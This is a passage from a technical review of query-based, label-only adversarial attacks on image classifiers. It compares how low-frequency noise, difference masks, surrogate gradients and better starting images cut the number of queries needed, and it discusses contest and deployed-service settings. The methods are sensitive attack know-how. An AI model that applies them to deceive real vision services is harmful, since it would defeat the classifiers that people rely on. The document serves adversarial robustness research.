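The longer step made the unbiased walk worse, so it alone cannot explain LF-BA's lead. With $\delta$ at 0.2 in both attacks, low-frequency noise reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.2. Compared with the better of the two unbiased walks, the factor was 3.4, or 1.8 in L2 distance. This is the best evidence in either version of the paper that the frequencies themselves matter. It also agrees with the flat-boundary estimate, in which a long sideways step helps only when the proposal is well aligned with the boundary normal.

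Counting only successful runs has the opposite effect, since it lowers the median more for whichever walk fails more often, probably the unbiased one. Brunner and colleagues' medians appear to cover all images, including failures, since their success rate with Perlin noise and the mask passes 50% at roughly 5,600 queries, close to the reported median of 5,485.

### Fixed ratios and the cost of choosing

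When Guo and colleagues used one frequency ratio for all images, high ratios improved quickly at first but then stalled, while low ratios improved more slowly but kept improving. The flat-boundary estimate may explain the stall. With $\delta = 0.2$, a proposal can succeed only if its alignment exceeds $0.1/R$, where $R$ is the current distance in multiples of the smallest perturbation. On the same network, the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations with an L2 distance of about 2. A distance of 6.98 therefore corresponds to $R \approx 3.4$ and requires an alignment above 0.029.

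How often a random proposal reaches this alignment depends on the captured share of the DCT block. The increase in the Carlini–Wagner error within each block gives a rough estimate of this share. No such measurement exists for $r = 1/4$, but the share cannot exceed 1.

| Ratio $r$ | Estimated captured share | Typical alignment | Proposals that can succeed at $R = 3.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | at most 1 | at most 0.010 | at most 1 in 450 |
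| 1/8 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 1 in 80 |
| 1/16 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 1 in 23 |

At $r = 1/4$, the walk would thus need at least several hundred queries for each accepted step, even before any attempt to move towards the original. Shortening $\delta$ would relieve this problem. LF-BA's fixed step is therefore partly responsible for the stall, which does not prove that the larger block has no useful directions left.

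The estimate does not explain why low ratios start slowly, since their better-aligned proposals should put them ahead from the beginning. Averaging may hide an early lead. Within the smallest block, at $r = 1/32$, even the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 44% of images, and a group of images with large errors can keep the average high while the others improve quickly. A plot of the median error would help test this.

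Hyperband avoids the choice between a fast start and a low final error, but its advantage depends on how one counts the queries of the runs it abandons. Suppose it starts one run for each of the four ratios, and the reported median of 1,128 refers only to the run that survives. The attacker then pays for four runs of 500 iterations, two more of 500, and the last 128 iterations of the survivor:

$$4 \times 500 + 2 \times 500 + 128 = 3{,}128 \text{ queries}.$$

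The saving relative to the unbiased walk's 4,020 queries falls from 3.6 times to 1.3 times. At the stricter distance, the same correction raises the count from 2,926 queries to 4,926 and reduces the saving from 4.9 times to 2.9 times. No correction is needed if the reported figures already include all parallel runs. Guo and colleagues' remark that the attack continues until the total number of queries reaches the limit supports this reading. An attacker could also avoid the question by fixing $r$ at 1/8, the value that did best in their tests with random noise.

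### What a better starting image saves

The savings of the BBA ablation all refer to walks that begin with a complete photograph of the target class. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, changed only this starting point. Their method works as follows:

1. Take several images of the target class and use a surrogate model to find the regions that matter most for the class, such as an animal's face.
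2. Smooth and enlarge these regions, so that they cover the main motif and depend less on the particular surrogate.
3. Cut them out, scale and shift them at random, and blend them into the original image. Make 50 such candidates.
4. Submit the candidates to the target model, beginning with the one closest to the original, and start the walk from the first that receives the target label.

One of the first ten candidates usually worked. The walk used BBA with Perlin noise and the mask. The network, number of images and distance limit were the same as in the BBA ablation. The query counts include the candidates tested at the start.

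| Starting image | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 5,000 | Success after 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, retuned attack | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The new starting image reduced the median number of queries by a factor of 3.6, more than Perlin noise did at the 33% level. The reduction shrinks to a factor of 2.2 at 80% success, which takes about 6,900 queries from the pasted patch and 15,000 from the full photograph. One would expect this from a head start, whereas the noise and mask biases save more when the comparison includes images that take longer.

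The mask may account for part of the gain. A pasted patch leaves most of the original image untouched, so the difference mask confines the search to a small region from the first step. Diehl and colleagues designed the patches with this in mind, but they did not run the new starting images without the mask, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of starting closer from the benefit of searching fewer pixels. It suggests that the mask's 1.6-fold saving in queries is specific to walks that start from a full photograph.

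Some pasted images already met the distance limit before the walk began. In one of them, a garter snake patch changed the label with a single query. Diehl and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark had reached its limits. They argued that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial just because the classifier labels it a dog. A limit of 25.89 is lenient enough that this problem also affects the BBA ablation, but less so because its starting photographs replace the whole picture.

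### Step sizes and the savings side by side

In the last row of the *Copy and Paste* results, tuning BBA's settings for the new starting images cut the median from 1,541 to 1,028 queries, a factor of 1.5. That is almost as much as the mask saved in the original ablation. A comparison between two variants can therefore be misleading if the settings suit one better.

Brunner and colleagues replaced the original step sizes and their adjustment rule, then kept the new scheme while switching biases on and off. This isolates the effect of the biases but probably understates how many queries they could save, because better-aligned proposals save far more when the attacker also takes longer steps. Tuning the steps separately for each variant would show how much of the gap between predicted and measured savings comes from the steps.

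Guo and colleagues did nearly the reverse, giving the biased walk its own step rule and leaving the unbiased one with the default. Their comparison therefore credits the low frequencies with gains that come from elsewhere. Once the extra query is removed, their median saving is 1.8 to 2.7 times, at or below the 2.7 times that Perlin noise saves in BBA. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different networks and Guo and colleagues' attacks were untargeted, while BBA's were targeted.

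The savings below are relative to the unbiased walk in the same study. For BBA they are the interpolated values at 33% success.

| Prior | Saving in queries | Limits of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise (BBA) | 2.7 times | One distance limit; step sizes not tuned separately for each variant |
| Difference mask (BBA) | 1.6 times | Depends on the starting image; targeted attacks only |
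| Surrogate gradient (BBA) | 1.2 times | One weak surrogate; weight set by trial and error |
| Perlin noise and mask (BBA) | 4.3 times | Starts from a full photograph; a pasted patch cuts the median by a further 3.6 times |
| All three (BBA) | about 5 times | The surrogate's contribution is negative at 10,000 queries |
| Low DCT frequencies (LF-BA), median | 3.6 times; 1.8 per iteration | Different step rule from the baseline; successful runs only; cost of choosing $r$ unclear |
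| Low DCT frequencies (LF-BA), average at L2 distance 6.98 | 4.9 times; 2.4 per iteration | Different step rule from the baseline; cost of choosing $r$ unclear |

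## Comparisons with later attacks

Most new decision-based attacks after 2019 do not use a random walk. Some use a batch of queries to estimate the boundary normal, then take one long step along it. Others look for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. The priors can be used without the walk, since an attack that needs random directions can draw them from low-frequency noise, and one that needs a gradient can use a surrogate's. But a prior that saves queries in the Boundary Attack may save few in a method that already uses queries efficiently.

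### Random walks at 300 queries

Shi and colleagues compared CAB with four other attacks on a budget of only 300 queries. One was the Evolutionary Attack, Dong and colleagues' method, which learns a variance for each pixel and draws its noise on a coarse grid. Another was Whey, which greedily removes noise from one group of pixels after another. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes), every attack started from the original plus enough uniform noise to change the label. The median L2 distances were:

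| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 5.87 | 8.43 |
| Boundary Attack | 4.15 | 6.69 |
| BBA | 4.06 | 6.41 |
| Whey | 4.12 | 6.22 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 3.45 | 5.81 |
| CAB | 3.16 | 5.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the unbiased walk removed 21% of the starting noise, BBA 24% and CAB 36%. BBA's lead over the unbiased walk is small partly because Shi and colleagues started all the walks with a sideways step of 0.1, twice the value that Brunner and colleagues chose for BBA. Smooth noise probably also helps less on such small pictures, where a recognisable shape may be only a few pixels wide.

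On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 pixel photographs), the attacks started from adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack had produced on a surrogate. Shi and colleagues tested 24 pairs of different surrogates and targets. In every pair, CAB came first and BBA beat the unbiased walk. For example, with DenseNet as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target, the median fell from 3.11 to 2.68 with the unbiased walk, 2.50 with BBA and 2.03 with CAB.

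The ranking changed when the surrogate and the target were the same network, which made the starting noise tiny. BBA then did worse than the unbiased walk in all eight cases. On ResNet-101, the median noise fell from 0.325 to 0.279 with the unbiased walk, 0.290 with CAB and 0.318 with BBA. Shi and colleagues suggest that sampling all pixels equally works better for such small noise. BBA is also at a disadvantage because a gradient-based attack on the target itself leaves fine detail that fits the network, which smooth proposals can fade but cannot refine.

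Rounding makes these eight cases hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues round every image to whole pixel values before submitting it. If their distances use a scale from 0 to 1, a sideways step of 10% of 0.325 changes a typical pixel by about a fiftieth of one grey level, and rounding removes most of that change.

CAB's ablation on Tiny-ImageNet starts from a median of 0.496. The variance rule alone reduced it to 0.314. Adding shrinking steps gave 0.293, adding the shifted mean instead gave 0.304, and the full attack reached 0.269. The first drop can't be attributed entirely to the variance rule, because the ablation doesn't include an unbiased walk. In a similar run from the main comparison, which started at 0.510, the unbiased walk reached 0.384 and CAB reached 0.263, so the unbiased walk achieved about half of CAB's total reduction.

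### Low frequencies in attacks that estimate the normal

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), from 2019, estimates the boundary normal from a batch of labels. QEBA does the same but draws its test perturbations from a smaller subspace. Each estimate uses 100 perturbations. In iteration $t$, the attack moves along the estimated normal by its current distance to the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$, then returns to the boundary by binary search on the line towards the original.

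Li and colleagues tested three subspaces, each with 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions, or one in 16. For the first, they enlarged 56 × 56 random values per colour channel to full size by bilinear interpolation. The second is the DCT block at $r = 1/4$. For the third, they computed gradients for 280,000 images, averaged them over five public networks, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the gradients vary most.

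They attacked ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs and counted a run as successful when the mean squared error fell below a limit:

| Subspace | Error below 0.001 after 5,000 queries | Below 0.001 after 10,000 | Below 0.0001 after 10,000 | Below 0.0001 after 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HSJA) | 16% | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| Enlarged noise | 40% | 74% | 32% | 70% |
| Low DCT frequencies | 42% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
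| Principal components | 36% | 74% | 20% | 68% |

Each of the 50 pairs accounts for 2 percentage points, so most of the differences between the subspaces mean little, but the gap to HSJA is real. At the looser limit, HSJA needed 10,000 queries to reach a 50% success rate, while the DCT version needed about 6,200 (estimated by interpolation), fewer by a factor of 1.6. At the stricter limit, HSJA needed 20,000 queries to reach 28%, while the DCT version needed about 9,600, fewer by a factor of 2.1.

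QEBA's theorem predicts a larger gain. If the subspace has a sixteenth of the dimensions and its captured share is a quarter, HSJA needs four times as many test perturbations as QEBA to estimate the normal equally well. But the attack also spends queries on binary searches, and a smooth subspace does not reduce the number these need. The curvature of the boundary may reduce the gain further.

The principal components did no better than enlarged noise, even though they required five extra networks and a lot of computation. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions. An attacker therefore has little practical reason to prefer the components, since smooth noise takes almost no computation to make.

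Later attacks that rely on geometry also used low-frequency sampling. SurFree searches planes containing one random direction, which it usually draws from low DCT frequencies. Triangle Attack does the same but moves by solving triangles with the law of sines. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the attack needs neither the boundary's normal nor a return to the boundary. CGBA estimates the normal, then searches along a semicircle in the plane that contains the normal, the original image and the current image. The semicircle suits a flat boundary because the closest adversarial point in the plane is where a perpendicular from the original meets the boundary, which lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original and current images.

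Restricting an attack to low frequencies does not make up for a weak search method. When Ma and colleagues ran Triangle Attack on Inception-v4 with only the lowest tenth of frequencies, the mean distance was 25.9 after 2,000 queries and still 22.1 after 10,000, while other attacks reached about 3. The frequency limit alone could explain this stall only if the low-frequency block captured less than 2% of the boundary normal. Guo and colleagues' gradient-based results imply that an even smaller block, at $r = 1/16$ on ResNet-50, captures about 17%. The stall therefore probably comes from the search itself.

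Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, tested how small the block should be. Their attack is score-based, but it uses CGBA's semicircle and draws its test perturbations from low DCT frequencies. In this experiment it had to replace the two most likely labels of 100 ImageNet pictures with two chosen ones, against ResNet-50. The median L2 distances were:

| Frequency ratio $r$ | Share of dimensions | After 4,000 queries | After 8,000 queries |
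|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 15.82 | 10.30 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 12.55 | 8.47 |
| 1/3 | 1/9 | 11.74 | 7.05 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 9.29 | 5.72 |
| 1/6 | 1/36 | 11.72 | 6.40 |
| 1/8 | 1/64 | 10.22 | 6.92 |

At $r = 1/4$, the attack got further with 4,000 queries than the unrestricted version did with 8,000. Restricting the search to low frequencies therefore at least halves the queries needed, even when the attacker sees confidence values, which reveal much more than labels. The best block size is less certain, because the two smallest blocks swap ranks between 4,000 and 8,000 queries.

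Guo and colleagues' random walk worked best at $r = 1/8$. Its fixed sideways step of 0.2 may explain the difference, since long steps rarely succeed in a larger block. An attack that returns to the boundary by binary search does not have this problem.

### Ray search and a measured weight for the surrogate

Ray-search attacks describe an adversarial example by its direction from the original. Let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial point in direction $\theta$. The attacker can measure $g$ by binary search, which turns yes-or-no answers into a continuous quantity to minimise. However, each measurement takes many queries.

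The first such attack, OPT, estimates the gradient of $g$ by measuring the distance again along slightly changed directions. Its successor, Sign-OPT, needs only one query per changed direction, in which it submits the image at the old distance along the new direction. If the image is no longer adversarial, the distance has grown, and Sign-OPT multiplies the random change by +1. Otherwise the distance has shrunk or stayed the same, and it multiplies the change by −1. It then adds up the results, typically over 200 changes.

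Ma and colleagues add surrogate gradients to this sum. The gradient they want is that of the surrogate's own distance function $g_s$, but a binary search has no derivative. They work around this with the surrogate's score margin $h(\theta, \lambda)$, which in an untargeted attack is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, at distance $\lambda$ along $\theta$. On the surrogate's boundary the margin is zero, so $h(\theta, g_s(\theta)) = 0$ in every direction. Differentiating this equation gives

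$$\nabla g_s(\theta) = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta h}{\partial h / \partial \lambda}.$$

Because the denominator is a single number, the ordinary gradient of the margin at the surrogate's boundary is parallel to the gradient of the distance. The attacker can find that boundary with a binary search on their own model, without querying the target.

In a targeted attack, a direction that leads to "piano" in the target model may lead to another class in the surrogate, or to none within reach. In these cases, Ma and colleagues choose a different target class for the surrogate before computing its gradient.

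Their two attacks differ in how they weight the surrogate:

- Prior-Sign-OPT treats the surrogate gradient as one more direction. It makes all directions orthogonal and gives each a weight of +1 or −1, at one query each.
- Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into a single vector by their signs. It then measures the slope of $g$ along this vector and along the surrogate gradient, using binary searches, and takes the slopes as weights.

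Prior-OPT weights each surrogate gradient by its measured slope, which avoids the hand-set weight that Ma and colleagues objected to in BBA. A useless surrogate gradient has a slope near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. If the gradient points the wrong way, its slope has the opposite sign and Prior-OPT reverses it, which BBA does not do.

### How much the surrogate should improve the gradient

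Ma and colleagues derive the expected cosine $a$ between the estimated and the true gradient. Let $q$ be the number of directions, $d$ the number of values in the image, and $\alpha$ the cosine between the surrogate gradient and the true one. For one surrogate and large $q$ and $d$, their theorems come close to

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Sign-OPT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[a] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}} \\ \text{Prior-Sign-OPT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[a] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\left(|\alpha| + (q-1)\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}\right) \\ \text{Prior-OPT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[a] \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{2q}{\pi d}} \end{aligned}$$

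For 200 directions and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, these give:

| Cosine of the surrogate $\alpha$ | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.202 |

A surrogate with $\alpha = 0.05$ doubles the accuracy of Prior-OPT but adds only 12% to that of Prior-Sign-OPT. The sign version gives the surrogate the same weight as each of the other 199 directions, so even a perfect surrogate would give an estimate with a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, Ma and colleagues calculate that Prior-Sign-OPT beats Sign-OPT when $\alpha$ is between 0.014 and 0.611, and does worse than Sign-OPT when $\alpha$ is higher.

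According to the theorems, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT when $\alpha^2$ exceeds about $2/(\pi d)$, which means a cosine of 0.002 in this example. That condition leaves out the queries used by the binary searches. If each search takes 20 queries, one Prior-OPT estimate takes 239 queries instead of 200. If Sign-OPT used the extra 39 queries on more random directions, Prior-OPT would beat it only if $\alpha$ exceeded about 0.013. This is still a weak requirement, but some surrogates don't meet it.

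Both attacks still need the random directions. Ma and colleagues tested the attacks without them in targeted attacks on GC ViT, a vision transformer. With one ResNet-50 surrogate and no random directions, the sign version stopped improving at a mean distance of 51.0. With random directions, it reached 12.6 after 20,000 queries, compared with 13.2 for Sign-OPT.

### Results against BBA

Ma and colleagues compared their attacks with BBA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran BBA with only its surrogate bias, at a weight of 0.3, and turned off Perlin noise and the mask. Brunner and colleagues had found those two biases far more useful than the surrogate in their ablation. The comparison is therefore a fair test of two ways to weight a surrogate, but not of BBA as a whole.

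Even this reduced version of BBA was ahead of Prior-OPT at first. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with the same surrogate, its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 38.8, compared with 49.3 for Prior-OPT. It also led on SENet-154 (24.4 against 29.6) and on the transformer ViT (22.7 against 26.6). By 2,000 queries Prior-OPT had overtaken it on all three models, and after 10,000 the distances on Inception-v4 were 14.2 for BBA and 4.0 for Prior-OPT. BBA's random walk can make progress with its first few queries, whereas Prior-OPT uses about 200 to estimate its first gradient.

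For an attacker with 1,000 queries, the starting image mattered more than the choice between these attacks. Ma and colleagues also started both from an adversarial example that PGD had produced on the surrogate. The table gives the share of untargeted runs on ResNet-101 that came within an L2 distance of 12.27:

| Attack | Usual start, 1,000 queries | PGD start, 1,000 queries | PGD start, 10,000 queries |
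|---|---|---|---|
| BBA (surrogate bias only) | 47.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Prior-OPT | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.5% |

The surrogate here was ResNet-50, which is closely related to the target, so the PGD example usually transferred well. Inception-v4 has a limit of 16.38 because its images are larger. On that model, the better starting point raised BBA's success rate after 1,000 queries from 16.3% to 43.9%.

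Prior-OPT, which measures the surrogate's weight, needed fewer queries than Sign-OPT, the same attack without a surrogate. On ResNet-101, Sign-OPT reached a mean distance of 4.75 after 10,000 queries. By interpolation, Prior-OPT reached the same distance after about 2,800, a reduction by a factor of 3.6. On Inception-v4 the factor was 3.1. In Brunner and colleagues' ablation, the surrogate reduced BBA's queries by a factor of only 1.2, though that test used a different surrogate and targeted attacks.

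The saving disappears when the surrogate is too different from the target model. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, Prior-OPT was barely better than Sign-OPT against the Swin Transformer (distances of 9.6 and 9.9 after 10,000 queries) and worse against ViT (5.2 and 4.6). Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced Prior-OPT's distances to 4.9 for Swin and 3.6 for ViT.

Adding surrogates usually helped Prior-OPT, because it weights each one by its slope. The largest gain came in untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which Ma and colleagues used as a classifier with 1,000 classes. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images, Prior-OPT with one surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 51.4%, and Prior-OPT with five surrogates on 89.8%, even though all five were trained on ImageNet labels rather than captions.

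The measured weight was less useful in targeted attacks. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate led Prior-Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (49.8 against 55.4) but was well behind after 20,000 (19.8 against 11.7). Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, reached 16.3. Ma and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's cosine is often small in targeted attacks, so the benefit of the binary searches doesn't justify the queries they use. This agrees with the estimate that Prior-OPT needs a higher cosine than the theorems require.

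### The two priors in one attack

Xu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Prior-OPT, sped up ray search with momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses a running record of past updates to look ahead in the direction the search is moving, and estimates the gradient there. They prove that if the distance function is smooth and convex, the error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps, compared with their bound of $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. Real distance functions are not convex, so the proof explains why momentum can help but does not predict query counts.

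PARS-OPT is the version that uses surrogates, which it weights by measured slopes, as Prior-OPT does. The suffix "-S" means the attack draws its random directions from a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, the size QEBA uses. This subspace is presumably also smooth, since a random subspace would not reduce the number of queries.

Together these variants form an ablation like the one for BBA. The table gives mean L2 distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The first and second surrogates are Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT for Swin.

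| Priors | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Subspace | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| One surrogate | 3.82 | 13.67 | 5.01 | 7.29 |
| Subspace and one surrogate | 3.54 | 7.84 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| Subspace and two surrogates | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

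The subspace reduced the distance by between 42% and 58% in every column. The surrogates did as well or better in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 but made almost no difference in targeted ones. Interpolating between the published distances gives the saving from the subspace alone:

| Network and attack | Queries without the subspace | Queries with it, same distance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
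| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | about 4,600 | 2.2 times |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | about 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| Swin, untargeted | 10,000 | about 5,800 | 1.7 times |
| Swin, targeted | 20,000 | about 12,200 | 1.6 times |

These savings are close to those of Guo and colleagues' walk when measured in iterations instead of queries. They are also better evidence that the subspace itself helps, because the step rule does not change. The larger saving on Inception-v4 may just be due to its larger images, for which 9,408 dimensions are 1/28 of the total instead of 1/16.

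In this attack, the priors interfere with each other. Adding one or two surrogates to the subspace made every targeted result worse. Adding the subspace to two surrogates made both untargeted results worse, especially early on. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, the mean distance was 9.9 without the subspace and 20.5 with it. Perlin noise and the mask had combined without loss in BBA, but they affect different properties of the noise, its smoothness and its position. A surrogate gradient and a smooth subspace may supply much the same coarse directions, and each surrogate also requires binary searches.

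Xu and colleagues also ran earlier attacks on the same images. Their BBA figures match Ma and colleagues' runs with only the surrogate bias. AHA is the history-driven random walk that keeps a running mean of past draws, here with draws from a reduced subspace. The mean L2 distances on Inception-v4 were:

| Attack | Priors | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
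|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | One surrogate | 28.4 | 14.2 | 56.3 | 22.6 |
| AHA | Subspace, past queries | 42.1 | 8.5 | 54.1 | 8.1 |
| HSJA | None | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
| QEBA | Subspace | 16.5 | 3.7 | 58.3 | 9.3 |
| CGBA-H (a variant of CGBA) | Subspace | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 11.6 |
| Prior-OPT | Two surrogates | 13.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 18.0 |
| PARS-OPT | Two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |
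| ARS-OPT-S | Subspace | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |

The random walk can still compete with later attacks. In long targeted attacks on Inception-v4, AHA finished ahead of QEBA, CGBA-H and every version of Prior-OPT, and only the ray searches in a subspace were clearly competitive with it. On Swin, AHA finished behind QEBA, with a distance of 13.7 compared with 8.9. However, BBA reached a distance of 35.3 on Swin after 2,000 targeted queries, and only ARS-OPT-S was lower, at 34.8.

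Surrogates are therefore most useful when the attacker wants any wrong label and has few queries and a model similar to the target. For a long targeted attack, a smooth subspace works better and takes fewer resources. QEBA, which needs no surrogate, also did slightly better than Prior-OPT with one surrogate in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 (3.7 against 4.0 after 10,000 queries).

### Frequency statistics for the starting direction

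Another family of attacks limits the largest change to any single value instead of the L2 distance. Under this limit, strong perturbations often change every value by the full permitted amount, so the attacker only has to decide whether each value goes up or down. RayS, from 2020, starts by raising all values together. It then flips the signs of the changes in each half of the list in turn, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip if it brings the boundary closer. A later attack, ADBA, compares pairs of such flips instead of measuring each distance precisely.

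Neither attack uses frequencies explicitly, but both begin with coarse patterns. Raising all values brightens the whole picture, which is a change at the lowest frequency. The first flips affect long runs of neighbouring values, and fine detail comes only after many rounds. The search order therefore acts as a low-frequency prior that gradually relaxes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, make the prior explicit and adapt it to each picture. Their attack, DPAttack, builds its starting direction before it sends any query:

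1. Divide the clean image into blocks and apply the cosine transform to each.
2. Derive a sampling distribution from the image's frequency statistics, guided by how sensitive models are to each frequency band.
3. Draw random coefficients from this distribution and apply the inverse transform.

A fixed DCT block uses the same frequencies for every picture, whereas this starting direction can contain more fine detail for a picture of gravel than for one of a clear sky. Liu and colleagues report that it lies closer to the boundary than random starting directions and agrees better with the signs of the true gradient.

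They also calculate how many random sign patterns an unguided search would need to have an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, their bound gives about 15 trillion. The bound is very loose. A direct estimate from the bell-shaped distribution of cosines gives about 46 million, which is still far beyond any attacker's query budget.

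After initialization, DPAttack replaces the equal halves and quarters of RayS with groups that follow the pattern of the starting direction. Equal groups can cut across a coherent patch and combine values that should go up with values that should go down. Flipping such a group helps in one part and hurts in another, so the query provides little information. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, especially with few queries.

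## Trials on defended models and deployed services

Researchers ran most of the tests above on public networks that they could study and rerun at will. In 2018 and 2019 they also tried biased sampling on models that other teams had hardened, on standard filtering defences and on commercial services. Such trials can show that a prior works on a target that nobody tuned it for. They are less useful for measuring how many queries each prior saves, because the attacker cannot choose the target and usually gets few runs.

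### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The largest of these trials was a contest that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues organised for the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and describe in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020). Participants entered robust models, untargeted attacks or targeted attacks, and the organisers ran the attacks against the models. An attack could make 1,000 queries for each 64 × 64-pixel picture and received only labels. Its score was the median L2 distance over all pictures and the five best models at the time. Participants could enter up to five times a day, which left some room for tuning, but the final evaluation used 500 secret pictures.

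Two contest rules made attacks easier than they might be against a real service. A model had to give the same label whenever it received the same image, and it could not keep a record of earlier queries. A company running a real service can add randomness to its answers or block a customer who sends hundreds of nearly identical images. In their 2017 paper, Brendel and colleagues expected decision-based attacks to be less affected than other attacks by randomness inside a model, but the contest did not test this.

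The top three defences all relied on adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. The winning team also penalised its networks for changing their output when a picture changed slightly. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced this method, the perturbations that fooled the winning entry were 11.41% longer on average than those that fooled the runner-up.

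Before entering the Boundary Attack, Brunner and colleagues tried a much cruder untargeted attack. They used Gaussian noise to pick random points at a fixed distance from the original and queried the model for a label. Whenever the label was wrong, they reduced the distance by binary search and continued guessing. Replacing the Gaussian noise with Perlin noise cut the median distance by 62% and put the attack in the top ten of the untargeted track.

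| Attack | Noise | Median L2 distance | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, untargeted | Gaussian | 11.15 | 10.1% of the range |
| Random guessing, untargeted | Perlin | 4.28 | 3.9% |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Gaussian | 20.2 | 18.2% |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Perlin | 15.1 | 13.6% |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Perlin and surrogate | 9.5 | 8.6% |

The clearest evidence for smooth noise in the contest comes from random guessing, which has no sideways or source steps whose sizes could favor one kind of noise. On a flat boundary, a guess succeeds if its distance times its alignment with the boundary normal exceeds the shortest distance to the boundary. The ratio of 11.15 to 4.28 suggests that Perlin patterns were about 2.6 times as well aligned as Gaussian noise. Under the flat-boundary estimate, a walk with that advantage would need about 6.8 times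 fewer queries.

Perlin noise had a smaller effect on the targeted walk, reducing its median distance by 25%, from 20.2 to 15.1. Far from the original, the estimated distance shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so reaching the same distance without Perlin noise would take at least 1.8 times as many queries. The exact factor depends on how far away the walks started, which Brunner and colleagues do not report. They also do not say whether all five runs faced the same models, and the organisers updated the list of opponents twice during the contest.

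Brunner and colleagues chose low frequencies because the 2017 winners cleaned their inputs with denoisers and random transformations, which remove fine detail. None of the three winning models of 2018 used such a filter, yet Perlin noise still worked. Adversarially trained networks are presumably sensitive to smooth changes themselves, and frequency-limited attacks can test this directly.

### Why the surrogate helped more than on ImageNet

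Adding surrogate gradients at a weight of $w = 0.5$ reduced the median distance by another 37%, to 9.5, and the attack placed second in the targeted track. In the ImageNet ablation, the surrogate had been the least useful of the three biases. Brunner and colleagues attribute the difference to a better surrogate, which combined two networks that the organisers had given to all participants, a plain ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

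Other entrants also found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates. In Brendel and colleagues' report, Rony and Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, compare an adversarially trained surrogate with a normally trained one for attacking an adversarially trained DenseNet-161. The adversarially trained surrogate's gradient led to the target's boundary at a much shorter distance. The team that won the targeted track also got better transfer from surrogates that balanced accuracy on clean and adversarial images. These targets were all adversarially trained, so the results do not show that such a surrogate would have helped as much against the undefended network in the ablation.

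The contest also stopped after 1,000 queries, whereas the ablation ran for 15,000. After fewer queries, a walk is less likely to have gained all it can from the surrogate direction. The contest measured distance, while the ablation counted runs that ended below a fixed limit. A surrogate can shorten many perturbations without raising that count if they stay above the limit.

Image size probably does not explain the difference. White noise has a typical alignment of 1/111 in a 64 × 64 image but only 1/518 in a 299 × 299 image, so a surrogate with the same cosine has less advantage over white noise in the smaller image.

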